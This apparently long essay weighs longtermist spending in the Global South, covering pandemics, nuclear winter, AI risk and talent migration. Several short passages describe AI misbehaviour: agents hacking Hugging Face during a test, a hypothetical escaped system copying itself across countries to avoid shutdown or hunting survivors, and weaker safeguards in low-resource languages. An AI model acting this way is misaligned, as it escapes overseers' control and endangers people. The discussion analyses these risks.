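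*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself recursively. They also hold that benefits and risks come from deploying AI, not from developing it. That became harder to believe after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, because the harm happened without anyone having to adopt the technology.

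Even if most institutions adopt AI slowly, attackers may not, because they don't have to reorganise a company first. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). They think restrictions on the best models gain a few months at most, because open-weight models soon catch up. They would focus instead on resilience, for example by using AI to find security flaws in schools, hospitals and power grids, and by screening orders for synthetic DNA. These measures would help even if their view of AI is wrong.

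This is probably the best support available for Mubarak's position, since it makes resilience the main defence. But Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience needs legislators, agencies and many other bodies to work together, and that the US government isn't known for doing this well. A reader in Argentina argued more sharply that the whole view assumes capable regulators, working courts and an active civil society, which much of the world lacks.

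Another complication for longtermists is that, if AI spreads as electricity has, a gap in access is more likely to last for generations than to be permanent. Electricity has spread to poor countries late and unevenly. Some, such as Bangladesh, now have nearly universal access, but hundreds of millions of people, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa, still have none.

### How a gap could become permanent

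In 2025 Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, examined whether one country could outgrow all the others without conquering any of them. Ordinary growth wouldn't be enough, because if two economies both grow at 3 percent a year and one starts twice as large, the larger one will still be twice the size of the other in a century. But if AI does the work and helps to invent better AI, a larger economy might also grow faster.

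Suppose that every time an economy doubles in size, its next doubling takes half as long. An economy of size 1 takes ten years to reach 2. A larger one that starts at 2 reaches 4 in five years and 8 in another two and a half, and it reaches 32 a little over nine years from the start. By then the smaller economy hasn't finished its first doubling. The larger economy's head start alone has raised its share of their combined output from two thirds to about 94 percent.

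Real economies would eventually run short of energy, land or materials, and this would slow the leader's growth. Other countries could also copy its technology or buy its AI services, as countries usually have with earlier technologies. The lead would last only if the leader could keep its best systems to itself, or use its temporary advantage to seize something that others could never get back. This is still the clearest route from unequal growth to lock-in, and it makes Mubarak's two-tier world more plausible than job figures do.

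But it divides the world differently than Mubarak does. If the US outgrew everyone, Germany and Japan would be left behind along with Nigeria and Bangladesh. Nigeria could have excellent AI officials and still fall from a small share of world output to almost none. A promise to share the gains would help Nigeria more, but the US or China would have to make that promise.

### The sums

A simple calculation with invented values shows how much the speed of change matters. Each value represents how much good a dollar does for the long-run future.

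| | If change is sudden | If change is gradual |
|---|---|---|
| A dollar to the hubs | 10 | 3 |
| A dollar to the Global South | 0 | 6 |

Let *p* be the chance that change is sudden. A dollar to the hubs is then worth 10*p* + 3(1 − *p*) on average, and a dollar to the South is worth 6(1 − *p*). The South is the better choice only if *p* is below 3/13, or about 23 percent. A funder who puts the chance of sudden change at 40 percent agrees with Mubarak that gradual change is more likely, but should still prefer the hubs, by 5.8 to 3.6. At 20 percent, the South is slightly better, by 4.8 to 4.4.

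So even if Mubarak is right about the experts, it isn't enough. What matters is the size of two advantages: 10 for the hubs if change is sudden, and 3 for the South if it is gradual. The threshold is the South's advantage divided by the sum of the two. Changing one value at a time gives these results:

| Change to the example | The South wins if the chance of sudden change is below |
|---|---|
| None | 23% |
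| Hubs worth 30 if sudden | 9% |
| Hubs worth 5 if gradual | 9% |
| South worth 4 if sudden | 33% |
| South worth 12 if gradual | 47% |
| South worth 3 if gradual | It never wins |

For the South to be the better choice whenever gradual change is more likely than not, a dollar given there would have to be worth 13 if change is gradual, more than four times as much as a dollar given to the hubs.

The 6 is also an average of two competing views of what gradual change would be like. If AI is a normal technology, a gap between countries is less likely to be permanent, and the dollar might be worth 2. If people everywhere are slowly losing influence, it might be worth 10. The average is 6 if these views are equally likely to be right. If the normal technology view is three times as likely, the average is 4, which lowers the threshold to 9 percent.

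### Whether gradual change favours the South

The example assumes that a dollar to the South does most of its good in a gradual world, but AI could arrive soon and still change things gradually. If Metaculus is right about 2032, a programme that starts now has six years before general AI exists. Kulveit and colleagues mention South Korea and Taiwan, where investment in education and the rule of law helped bring about democracy after two generations. Training a few officials is much quicker, but if there is only an even chance that a country's institutions will be ready in time, the 6 in the example falls to 3. A dollar to the South then does no more good than a dollar to the hubs, even if change is certain to be gradual.

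The hubs may also be the best place to resist a gradual loss of influence. To track the loss, Kulveit and colleagues want to measure AI's share of economic output and how many big corporate decisions AI systems make, among other things. Much of that information belongs to companies in rich countries. Competition is an even bigger obstacle, because if Kenya kept people in charge of its businesses and army while its rivals automated theirs, it could fall behind. A lasting solution therefore probably needs an agreement that includes the US and China. These considerations might raise the hubs' value under gradual change from 3 to 5, which would lower the threshold to 9 percent.

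But some of the work has to be local. Nobody in California can keep Bangladesh's courts independent or stop its police from buying a surveillance system. An agreement between the United States and China might slow the automation of armies but still leave many smaller governments free to ignore their citizens.

Slow change also makes it easier to wait. Suppose a funder can make one grant now and another in ten years, one to the hubs and one to the Global South, and that sudden change, if it happens, comes before the second grant. If change is gradual, the order makes no difference, because the two grants do the same total good either way. If it is sudden, only the first grant counts, so the funder should start with the hubs. By the time of the second grant, the funder would also know much more about how fast AI was changing the world.

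That result holds only if the grant to the South is just as good ten years later. If waiting reduces its value from 6 to 4, the South should come first when the chance of sudden change is below one in six. Some opportunities get worse with time. Brazil is writing its AI law now, and a safety institute would be easier to include in the bill than to add afterwards. Officials who learn about frontier AI this year could be running ministries by 2036. A reserve of backup generators, by contrast, will be about as easy to buy in ten years, though that would be too late if the attack it was meant for had already happened.

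## When resilience in one region protects the rest of the world

Longtermists have much more reason to pay for defences that also protect other countries, because a disaster that stays in one country rarely threatens the long-run future. A laboratory in Lusaka that detects a new virus two weeks early could help patients in Lima as well, while a backup generator in Lusaka helps only the Zambian hospital it keeps running. Mubarak's case is therefore stronger if many of the defences a poor country could build would also protect people elsewhere.

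### Three stages of a catastrophe

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide extinction into three stages. A catastrophe has to start, then become global, then kill everyone or leave the survivors unable to recover. Defences can prevent the catastrophe, contain it before it spreads, or make sure that somebody survives and can rebuild. They call only the last of these resilience, but in Mubarak's broader sense, resilience can help at any stage.

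They write the risk of extinction as *c* × *g* × *e*, where *c* is the chance that a catastrophe happens, *g* is the chance that it then becomes global, and *e* is the chance that a global catastrophe causes extinction.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 0.1 chance this century that someone releases an engineered pathogen, a 0.2 chance that it then spreads worldwide, and a 0.1 chance that a worldwide pandemic kills everyone. The risk of extinction is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.002, or 1 in 500. Halving any of the three numbers halves the risk, so a funder should look for the one that is easiest to halve. A number close to 1 is usually a bad choice. If a large asteroid hit the Earth, for example, the damage would almost certainly be global whatever anyone did, so it makes more sense to deflect asteroids or secure food supplies.

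Suppose one region accounts for a fifth of the places where the pandemic could start, and makes a release there half as likely. Its part of the 0.1 falls from 0.02 to 0.01. This lowers the world's chance of a release to 0.09 and the extinction risk to 0.0018, a drop of only a tenth in each. Malawi has about a quarter of one percent of the world's people. If its share of the starting points matched its share of the population, halving the chance of a release there would lower the total risk by about an eighth of one percent.

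This assumes that an outbreak is equally likely to get out of control wherever it starts. Suppose instead that the chance is 0.4 in this region, because few clinics there would detect it, and 0.15 everywhere else. The average is still 0.2 and the total risk is still 0.002, but the region now accounts for 40 percent of it. Halving the releases there lowers the total by a fifth, to 0.0016. Improving the region's clinics until the chance there is also 0.15 would lower it slightly more, to 0.0015. So a region's weakness can make it a better place to spend money, as long as its disasters spread to other places.

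Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also classify catastrophes by how they get through each stage. These are three of their examples:

| Catastrophe | How it starts | How it becomes global | How it threatens everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists release an engineered virus | Malice | It passes from person to person | People carry it wherever they go |
| A false alarm starts a nuclear war | Accident | A few people control many weapons | Nuclear winter makes it too hard to live |
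| An AI system kills people to stop them interfering with its goals | Harm that nobody foresaw | A sudden improvement in the system | It seeks out the survivors |

The model has limits, most of which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out. It doesn't cover how to divide money between risks, or how a defence at one stage can help or hinder another. It also covers only extinction, not a permanent worldwide dictatorship. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think a large budget should usually cover all three stages, because the cheapest improvements at each stage run out. If a small budget would run out before they do, the funder could reasonably spend it all on one stage.

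### Weakest links and best shots

A public good benefits people whether or not they helped pay for it. Economists used to assume that the amount available was the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that it can also depend only on the smallest contribution or only on the largest. *System Reliability and Free Riding*, by Varian, illustrates the difference with a city's defences. Every builder's work helps if the wall's overall strength matters, but only the lowest point matters if attackers will come over it, and the highest wall may be enough if the city has several.

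Suppose three countries put in 2, 5 and 9 units of effort:

| | Total effort | Weakest link | Best shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 16 | 2 | 9 |
| The weakest country adds 1 | 17 | 3 | 9 |
| The strongest country adds 1 | 17 | 2 | 10 |

Funders can improve a weakest-link good only by helping the weakest country, but that help does nothing for a best-shot good. If the good depends on total effort, they should spend wherever an extra unit of effort costs least.

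Resources' *Why we need to focus on global public goods* gives an example of each kind. Limiting climate change depends on everyone's combined emissions. Deflecting an asteroid would take one successful effort, which a single country might make. Eradicating smallpox depended on the weakest link, because the virus had to be stopped everywhere. The last endemic case was in Somalia in 1977. The country still had a government then that could help isolate the patient and vaccinate his contacts, but that government fell in 1991.

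Hirshleifer found that countries come closer to providing enough of a weakest-link good than of a total-effort good, and fall furthest short on a best-shot good. A country that contributes nothing to a weakest-link good gets nothing, so it has no reason to leave the work to others. But Sandler (2020) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about COVID-19, judging the best-shot activities more likely to succeed. Money probably explains much of the difference. *COVID-19 Activities* (2023) explains that a poor country may want to match everyone else's effort but be unable to afford it. Rich countries can pay the difference, but each would prefer another rich country to do it. The prospects get worse as more poor countries need help and as more rich countries could give it.

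A longtermist funder could be useful when a poor country's weakness endangers everyone and richer governments are waiting for each other to pay. The next step is to find out which of the main dangers fit this description.

### A misaligned frontier system

Local resilience probably helps least against a powerful AI system that has escaped its developer's control. Suppose the chance of losing control is 0.05, the chance that this leads to a global catastrophe is 0.95, and the chance that the catastrophe leads to extinction is also 0.95. The risk of extinction is then about 0.045. If better hospitals and emergency supplies worldwide lowered the chance that a catastrophe leads to extinction to 0.9, the risk would still be about 0.043. Halving the chance of losing control would lower it to about 0.023.

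The last number might change even less, because a hostile AI system, unlike an asteroid, might look for survivors. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn that such a system could anticipate people's plans for survival. People in a well-stocked valley in Patagonia might survive a nuclear winter but still be easy for it to find.

Preventing a loss of control over AI is mostly a weakest-link good, because it depends on the least careful developer able to build a system dangerous enough to cause one. If four of five such companies are careful, the fifth can still cause the catastrophe. Varian shows that when contributors differ in how burdensome they find the effort, weakest-link systems become less reliable as more contributors join. More frontier developers would therefore raise the risk, even if the average developer were as careful as before.

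Inventing a safeguard, by contrast, is a best-shot good, because one team can publish a method that every developer can use. But somebody still has to persuade developers to use it, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that developing better tools for managing risk does little by itself to get them adopted. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how companies and governments each benefit when others invest in safety but would rather not pay for it themselves, and warns that a country might sign an agreement and carry on in secret.

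*The 2026 Singapore Consensus* also concludes that coalitions are often better placed to deal with AI risks than single companies or countries, because the risks are global. This is a good argument for including every frontier developer in an agreement, but a much weaker one for including every country. Adding a country with no frontier developers, such as Malawi, would not make the least careful developer any more careful.

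The argument for ignoring the later stages assumes that the escaped system is too capable for anyone to stop. But weaker systems also get out of control, as when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 and no global catastrophe followed. If a moderately capable system copied itself onto rented computers in a dozen countries, people would have to shut down every copy, and one uncooperative host could prevent that. Officials in India or the UAE, where companies are planning very large data centres, would then matter a great deal. This is speculative, but it makes the longtermist case for funding incident training in Delhi stronger than the case for funding hospital backup generators.

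### An engineered pandemic

A pandemic gives people far more time to respond. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call it a cascading risk, meaning the damage grows through many moderate steps, each of which somebody could interrupt. Early steps are much easier to interrupt than late ones. If cases double every four days, health workers who find an outbreak 20 days sooner face 32 times fewer cases.

An epidemic grows as long as each infected person infects more than one other on average. In the simplest standard model, this average is *aS*/*b*, where *a* is how easily the disease spreads, *S* is the number of people who can still catch it, and *b* is how quickly patients stop being infectious. If the average is 3, preventing just over two thirds of infections makes the outbreak shrink. Quarantine lowers *a*, and a good vaccine can too. A new strain can raise *a* again or let people catch the disease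 a second time.

Different parts of this work are different kinds of public good. *COVID-19 Activities* classifies identifying a virus or a new variant as best-shot, because once one laboratory has done it, the rest of the world can use the result. It classifies tracking outbreaks and imposing quarantines as weakest-link, because infected travellers from the least careful country can restart the epidemic elsewhere. Such weak links can persist for a long time. For example, vaccination has eliminated wild polio almost everywhere, but the virus still survives in Afghanistan and Pakistan.

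Early detection needs both advanced laboratories and people who can collect samples where an outbreak starts. A laboratory in Atlanta can't identify a virus circulating in Kisangani unless someone there collects a sample. A nurse has to notice something odd, a courier has to move the sample, and an official has to report the result, which may be the hardest part. In November 2021, scientists in southern Africa identified the Omicron variant of COVID-19 and told the world almost at once. Many governments responded by banning flights from the region. Everyone benefited from the warning, but the countries that gave it bore much of the resulting harm. A funder could pay for the laboratory, but only governments can promise not to punish countries for reporting what they find.

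Disease detection is the strongest case for longtermist spending in poor countries, though the claim that "detection anywhere helps everyone" is slightly overstated. An engineered virus might first appear in Chicago or Osaka, and a detection network in Zambia would then give no early warning. Accidental leaks can only happen where there are laboratories, most of which are in richer countries. Nobody has good figures for how likely a release is in each region, and a funder can't simply use population shares instead in the three-stage model. Busy airports with little disease testing nearby are a reasonable place to start funding detection, and some are in the Global South.

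If containment fails, survival becomes a best-shot good, because one group that escapes infection and can rebuild may be enough. In *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats*, Boyd and Wilson combined 14 indices into a score from 0 to 1 for island nations that might protect a technological society from a catastrophic pandemic. Australia scored 0.71, New Zealand 0.64 and Iceland 0.58, and all three are rich countries. Boyd and Wilson noted that islands had done relatively well against COVID-19, but thought even the best candidates had persistent weaknesses.

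Beckstead argued in 2015 that specially built refuges would add little, because submarine crews, people in existing shelters and isolated peoples would already be hard for a virus to reach. Those survivors might not be able to rebuild an industrial civilisation. But if he is right, money is better spent on detecting and containing a pandemic than on building a new bunker.

### Open-weight models and safeguards in other languages

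Restraint over open-weight models is a weakest-link good. If four developers could publish a dangerous model and three refuse, the fourth can still make one available to everyone. A funder therefore has to reach the least cautious developer capable of building such a model. The strongest open-weight models of September 2026 came from Beijing, so the relevant developers are in the Global South only if the term includes China.

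Once people have the model, much of the defence is local. Finding a flaw in widely used software and publishing a repair is a best-shot good, because one repair serves every user, but somebody still has to install it in each hospital and power station. An unrepaired computer in Lilongwe mostly endangers people in Lilongwe, though criminals can also use it to attack people elsewhere.

Most misuse of this kind would fall far short of an existential catastrophe. Fraud, faked videos and local blackouts can do terrible harm, but societies recover from them. The main exception is a model that helps someone make a dangerous pathogen. The threat is then an engineered pandemic, and everything that helps detect and contain other pandemics also helps with this one. Countries can isolate patients, for example, without knowing that AI was involved.

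Weaker safeguards in languages with little training data are a different problem, because a company that runs its own model can still fix them. Until it does, the model is only as well protected against a determined user as it is in its least protected language. These languages can be widely spoken. More than 200 million people speak Bengali, but the internet has far less text in Bengali than in English.

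An evaluator in Dhaka who finds such a gap can protect people everywhere, because the company only has to fix the model once. Few other jobs in a poor country affect a frontier system so directly, and this one doesn't require a data centre or a seat at a summit.

The value of this testing depends on the company acting on what the evaluator finds. Some of the work can also be done outside Bangladesh. Recognising an insult aimed at a minority there requires local knowledge, but a fluent Bengali speaker in London with the right scientific training could check whether a model gives away dangerous biology. Fixing the safeguards also helps much less when a model is open-weight, because users can remove them in every language at once. So this is a good reason to hire people who speak neglected languages, but a weaker one to build an institute in each country where those languages are spoken.

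### Failed harvests

The last case reverses the usual map, because some middle-income countries may be better placed to survive it than most rich ones.

After a nuclear war, smoke from burning cities could rise into the stratosphere, above the clouds. Rain can't wash it out there, so it would spread around the world and block sunlight for several years, as *Public health and nuclear winter* explains. Large volcanic eruptions can have a similar effect, mainly through the sulphur they release. Crops would then fail far from the war or the volcano.

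In *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock*, Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022) combined models of climate, crops and fisheries to estimate how many calories each country would have after a nuclear war, once its stored food had run out. They modelled six wars, which put between 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. In the models, more than 5 million tonnes of soot led to mass food shortages, and measures such as wasting less food made little difference. More than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia.

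These totals depend on how much smoke the fires would produce and how high it would rise, and researchers disagree about both. They also depend on how people adapt. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* examined diets made from foods that people could still produce with little sunlight. It found that adequate diets looked technically achievable even in the worst cases, if countries had prepared and could increase production quickly. Candidate foods include seaweed and protein that factories could grow from microbes that feed on methane.

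*Impact of the Tambora volcanic eruption of 1815 on islands* cites estimates of about 1 percent a year for the risk of an accidental nuclear war, with a range from 0.3 to 3 percent. If the risk stayed at 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one such war over 50 years would be about 40 percent, though not every such war would cause a severe winter.

Southern countries have some geographical advantages. No nuclear-armed state is in the Southern Hemisphere, and the hemisphere where the smoke starts usually cools more. The south's wide oceans keep temperatures steadier. Most large eruptions also seem to happen in the north. The Tambora study cites ice-core records from Greenland and Antarctica in which 1,113 of 1,850 eruptions, about 60 percent, are attributed to the Northern Hemisphere.

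According to the University of Otago, another study by Wilson and Boyd found five island nations that could probably still feed themselves even in an extreme nuclear winter: Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands. They would need more than food to keep a modern society going, though. New Zealand imports much of its fuel and would struggle if trade stopped. Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands have plenty of food but very little industry.

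In *No Place to Hide?*, Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026) reviewed 152 documents to compare countries worldwide across a wider set of disasters, including pandemics, cyberattacks and solar storms that could shut down power grids. They concluded that no country is safe from all of them. For a loss of sunlight, they ranked Australia first and Argentina, Brazil and New Zealand next.

Argentina and Brazil grow a lot of food and a variety of crops, and they are fairly remote from likely nuclear targets. They also have more industry than New Zealand, so they could make more of the things they now import. But Jehn and colleagues list high inequality and a history of political instability as weaknesses. A large harvest won't prevent a famine if the government falls, farmers can't get fuel, or nobody distributes the food fairly. Both countries would also do better if they arranged in advance to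 get crop varieties from the north, because most countries have none that could cope with a severe drop in temperature.

The ranking is useful but rough. Jehn and colleagues counted how often their sources mentioned each country, then added countries that seemed to fit the same description. They call the results illustrative and say that a proper ranking would need a numerical index. A detailed plan for Argentina would need to cover seed, fertiliser, fuel and the people in charge of rationing, and those details can't be worked out from the general case for the country.

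As with pandemics, survival here is a best-shot good. Australia probably has a good chance of surviving without longtermists' help, so preparing Argentina matters most if Australia fails. Suppose Australia has a 10 percent chance of failing and Argentina a 40 percent chance. If the two are independent, the chance that both fail is 4 percent. Preparations that lowered Argentina's chance to 20 percent would halve that to 2 percent. The gain is smaller if the same thing, such as an unexpectedly long winter, would ruin both countries. It is larger if Australia's most likely problem would not affect Argentina. For example, Australia's alliance with the United States might make it a target.

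But even 5 billion deaths would leave about 3 billion people alive. *Extinction of the human species* concludes that it is unclear whether nuclear war or a pandemic could plausibly kill everyone. For longtermists, the bigger worry may be a collapse from which the survivors never recover, or one that leaves them unable to deal with the next threat. A prepared Argentina could help prevent both outcomes, but nobody knows how likely either is.

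Preventing the war would be better still, and that depends most on whichever nuclear power is most likely to start one. India and Pakistan have nuclear weapons and a long history of conflict with each other. A group that made a war between them less likely could protect people on every continent, which makes it a better longtermist investment than many programmes labelled "global resilience".

### Choosing the country to fit the danger

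A few kinds of local capacity therefore protect people well beyond the country that has them:

| Capacity | How it helps the rest of the world | Where it might be worth funding |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and reporting new diseases | Everyone gets an earlier warning | Busy travel hubs with little disease testing |
| Testing AI safeguards in neglected languages | Companies can repair the model for all users | Wherever skilled speakers live |
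| Growing and distributing food with little sunlight | Survivors could help others rebuild | Argentina and Brazil, among others |
| Preventing nuclear crises | It could avert a worldwide famine | India and Pakistan |

Backup power, courts that can annul a fraudulent election, and income for people who lose their jobs to AI mostly protect local people. They can be excellent things to fund, but their benefits reach the long-run future less directly, so a funder needs a further argument for spending longtermist money on them.

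Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think that conditions such as bad global governance can weaken the defences against many catastrophes at once. A regional war, for example, could make countries less willing to share warnings about a new virus, even if the war never spread. *Extinction of the human species* similarly argues that a civilisation that handles ordinary disasters well will be better prepared for an extreme one. If that is right, stable institutions in Nigeria add to everyone's safety, which depends on the combined efforts of all countries. But each country's contribution may be small, and nobody has measured it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open whether an extra dollar reduces risk more when spent on these background weaknesses or on a specific danger.

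The label "Global South" doesn't help much in choosing between these grants. Southern Hemisphere countries have an advantage in a nuclear winter, but India, Bangladesh and Nigeria are north of the equator, and Jehn and colleagues list the Asian monsoon regions among the places most at risk. Australia and New Zealand are in the Southern Hemisphere but are rich. Argentina could matter a great deal after a volcanic eruption but hardly at all once a frontier AI system has escaped control. A disease laboratory in Kinshasa might be a better longtermist grant than one in Buenos Aires, but a stock of cold-tolerant seed would almost certainly do more good in Argentina.

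Mubarak's proposals focus on officials, regional councils and seats in global negotiations. But the clearest benefits to the rest of the world come from epidemiologists who can report an outbreak without fear, evaluators who speak neglected languages, and agronomists who know which crops will grow in a cold summer.

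## Training people at home or bringing them to the hubs

A funder who wants to support evaluators, epidemiologists and officials from the Global South can pay to train them at home or in the hubs. One who doubts that a new institute in Nairobi would last could still pay for a talented Kenyan to train in London and stay there. Funding people from the Global South but not institutions there is a middle position. It suits someone who thinks the hubs matter most but suspects that they recruit from too small a part of the world.

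### Three ways to take part

The Latin American survey describes three approaches in the region. People can join existing institutions in the North, such as AI companies and think tanks, build separate ones with their own models and computing power, or adapt Northern methods to local problems and use the results to change the wider agenda from home. The survey's Brazilian author prefers the third approach and calls it *antropofagia*, or cultural cannibalism, after the Brazilian modernists of the 1920s who wanted to devour foreign influences and make something of their own.

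The middle position amounts to paying for people to join the hubs. Some Latin Americans have already joined, including a Peruvian at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and several people at policy institutes in rich countries.

Building separately is the hardest option to justify with longtermist money. The survey's main example is LatamGPT, an open model coordinated by a Chilean centre and trained on regional text in Spanish, Portuguese and indigenous languages. It may represent the region better than an American model does, but the survey found no systematic safety tests of it, and building it gives people in Chile no say in what OpenAI trains.

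Reshaping the agenda can cost very little. The Goiás researchers used a method from the frontier companies to test models in Portuguese and found a weakness that those companies could fix. But in the survey author's judgment, the region has no permanent institution for technical safety research comparable to the leading Northern groups, so much of this work happens at weekends and stops when the volunteers get busy.

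### Missed talent

The best evidence that the world wastes talent comes from mathematics. Each country can send up to six teenagers to the International Mathematical Olympiad, where they all attempt the same six problems. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) followed all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000, recording who earned a doctorate in mathematics, what they published and how often others cited it. It then compared contestants from richer and poorer countries, holding score and year constant.

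Contestants from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to earn a mathematics PhD than equally high-scoring contestants from high-income countries. That is a large gap, since only about 22 percent of all contestants earned one. Those from low-income countries also produced 34 percent fewer publications and received 56 percent fewer citations. These last two figures are approximate because the regression uses logarithms, and an exact conversion would put the publication gap at about 29 percent.

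The gap in publications was 19 percent for lower-middle-income countries and 8 percent for upper-middle-income ones. The study used the World Bank's classification for 2000, under which India and Kenya were low-income and Argentina was upper-middle-income. A funder looking for missed talent should therefore expect to find more of it per high-achieving teenager in Bangalore or Nairobi than in Buenos Aires.

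Poor universities and a lack of money could explain the gap, but teenagers in poorer countries might also have trained harder to reach the same score, or have cared less about mathematics and more about getting into a good university. Agarwal and Gaule could not separate these explanations. They looked for signs that medallists from poorer countries had gone into other academic fields or visible industry jobs instead, and found none.

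They estimated that closing the gap would raise the contestants' total output by 10 percent in publications and 17 percent in citations. The gain is fairly modest, but the estimate includes only people who reached the Olympiad. High-income countries have about 15 percent of the world's people but supplied 48 percent of the contestants and 64 percent of the gold medallists. Ethiopia, Sudan and the Democratic Republic of Congo had never sent a team when the paper came out.

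### Whether moving makes people more productive

In *Why U.S. Immigration Barriers Matter for the Global Advancement of Science*, Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues (2021) looked at where 2,272 Olympiad medallists were working in 2016. Compared with medallists of the same score, country and year who stayed home, those who had moved to the US produced about four times as many citation-weighted publications, and those who had moved to Britain or elsewhere produced about twice as many.

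They also surveyed 610 mostly recent contestants in 2019. Among those from developing countries, 66 percent would have liked to study in the US as undergraduates, but only 25 percent did. In the whole sample, 67 percent stayed home, 15 percent went to the US and 19 percent went elsewhere. If everyone who wanted to study in the US had gone, 48 percent would have stayed home, 41 percent would have gone to the US and 11 percent would have gone elsewhere.

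If a stayer's output is 1, a migrant to the US produces 4.2 and any other migrant 2.2. Average output is then 0.67 × 1 + 0.15 × 4.2 + 0.19 × 2.2, or about 1.72. With the dream shares, it is 0.48 × 1 + 0.41 × 4.2 + 0.11 × 2.2, or about 2.44, which is 42 percent more. The published version of the study, *Why U.S. immigration matters for the global advancement of science* (Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues, 2023), raised the estimate to "up to 50 %".

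The calculation assumes that moving causes the whole difference, which it almost certainly doesn't. American universities hire mathematicians who are already doing well, and a teenage score can't measure everything that made them successful. If half of each group's advantage existed because stronger mathematicians were the ones who moved, the gain would fall from 42 to about 26 percent.

Agarwal and colleagues could trace only 55 percent of the medallists and assumed that the rest still lived in their home countries. Someone who left mathematics for a bank in New York might be hard to find, and would then be counted as someone who stayed home and was unproductive. This would make migration look better than it is. The calculation also leaves out anyone the newcomers might displace from university posts.

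Even so, one finding in the published study supports the case for moving people. Most of the difference arose because academics in the US produced more than academics who stayed home, and less of it because migrants were more likely to become academics. Helping a student get a university job in Dhaka may therefore close only part of the gap.

### Money and visas

Funders can pay tuition but can't issue visas, so it matters whether tuition or visas keep people away. When Agarwal and colleagues asked contestants from developing countries why they had not applied to American universities, 57 percent called tuition or living costs very important. Among respondents from both rich and poor countries, only 11 to 15 percent said the same about the immigration climate. Given a hypothetical choice between a funded place and an unfunded place at a higher-ranked university, 81 percent of those from developing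 countries chose the funded place.

This survey is encouraging for scholarships, but it covers undergraduates who were deciding whether to apply in the 2010s. It doesn't count anyone who won a place and then failed to get a visa, and mid-career engineers face different rules. The number of AI scholars moving to the US has also fallen sharply since 2017, which makes the survey look dated.

Moving abroad for a policy job is even harder. Some government posts require citizenship, a security clearance or a local law degree, and most of the work is in the capital. A Kenyan might reasonably move to Berkeley to do technical research, but would have a far better chance of writing AI rules in Nairobi.

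A regional centre could avoid some of these problems. Agarwal and colleagues mention IMPA, a public mathematics institute in Brazil that attracts students from all over South America. They also describe a model other countries could copy, which combines a top university, full scholarships and open borders. Few poor countries have the first two, though a training programme needs much less than a university.

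### What carries over to AI safety

In technical AI safety, as in mathematics, a few exceptional people may do much of the most important work. A mathematical Olympiad gold medallist was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the subject's most famous prize, as someone with a PhD from one of the ten best mathematics departments. If safety research is similar, failing to find one brilliant teenager in Lucknow could set the field back more than failing to train fifty fairly good ones.

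*Developing Math Talent Worldwide* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 620 gifted students nominated by Olympiad organisations in 44 countries. One group was offered an 18-week advanced course, and the comparison group got equivalent materials to study alone. The offer raised final exam scores by only 0.16 standard deviations, but about half of the students who received it barely took part. For those who engaged fully, the estimated gain was 0.66 standard deviations. A good online AI safety course advertised in Lagos is therefore unlikely to achieve much unless someone also keeps the students engaged.

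AI safety also has a different shortage from mathematics. Employers mostly lack senior people who can work without supervision and teach beginners, along with experienced managers and people who combine technical and policy knowledge. A 2026 review of hiring in the field forecast that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish technical research fellowships that year, about twice McAleese's estimate of the number of people working full-time in AI safety in September 2025. Many of these fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants.

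A programme that turns more undergraduates into junior researchers may therefore only lengthen the queue, wherever the undergraduates come from. This weakens the analogy with the Olympiad, but there is still a case for looking in the South. An experienced security engineer in Bangalore or a senior civil servant in Pretoria could fill a gap, and the usual student programmes wouldn't reach either of them.

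### What the programmes have achieved

Most of the evidence comes from the programmes themselves. Condor Camp's *AI Safety Camp South Africa* reports results from week-long camps in two countries. BAISH's *Help the Argentinian AI Safety Community Grow* covers the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub, which started the AISAR research scholarship. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* describes a three-month programme in Cape Town.

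| Programme | People trained | Known cost | Later careers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condor Camp, Brazil (closed) | Three camps, total unclear | At least $953,662 in grants, some of it perhaps for other work | 4% in AI safety positions |
| Condor Camp, South Africa, 2024 | 24 | $61,004 | Two reached later stages of job or fellowship applications |
| AI Futures Fellowship, Mexico City (closed) | No public total | $390,155 grant | No public evaluation |
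| AISAR, Buenos Aires | 6 in 2025, 15 planned next | $600 a month each, plus computing and staff | No separate figures |
| Cooperative AI fellowship, Cape Town, 2026 | 10 | No public total | Too early to tell |

MATS, the best-known research training programme in the hubs, reports that 80 percent of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, and that 10 percent founded organisations. Condor's 4 percent is far lower, but both programmes' figures are self-reported, and they took very different people. MATS picks applicants who can already do research and often want a career in the field, while Condor looked for students who were new to it and ran for a week. Many MATS alumni might have joined the field anyway.

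Condor's number is still low. According to *Condor Camp*, an article by the Brazilian university FGV, the third camp had 17 places for Brazilians. If the earlier camps were about the same size, 4 percent would be two people. One of the article's examples of a "position" is a research fellowship, which may not be a permanent job. The article also reports that 23 percent of participants had done some safety research and 25 percent were working on community building. Two participants wrote a handbook on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, and started a class on it at their university.

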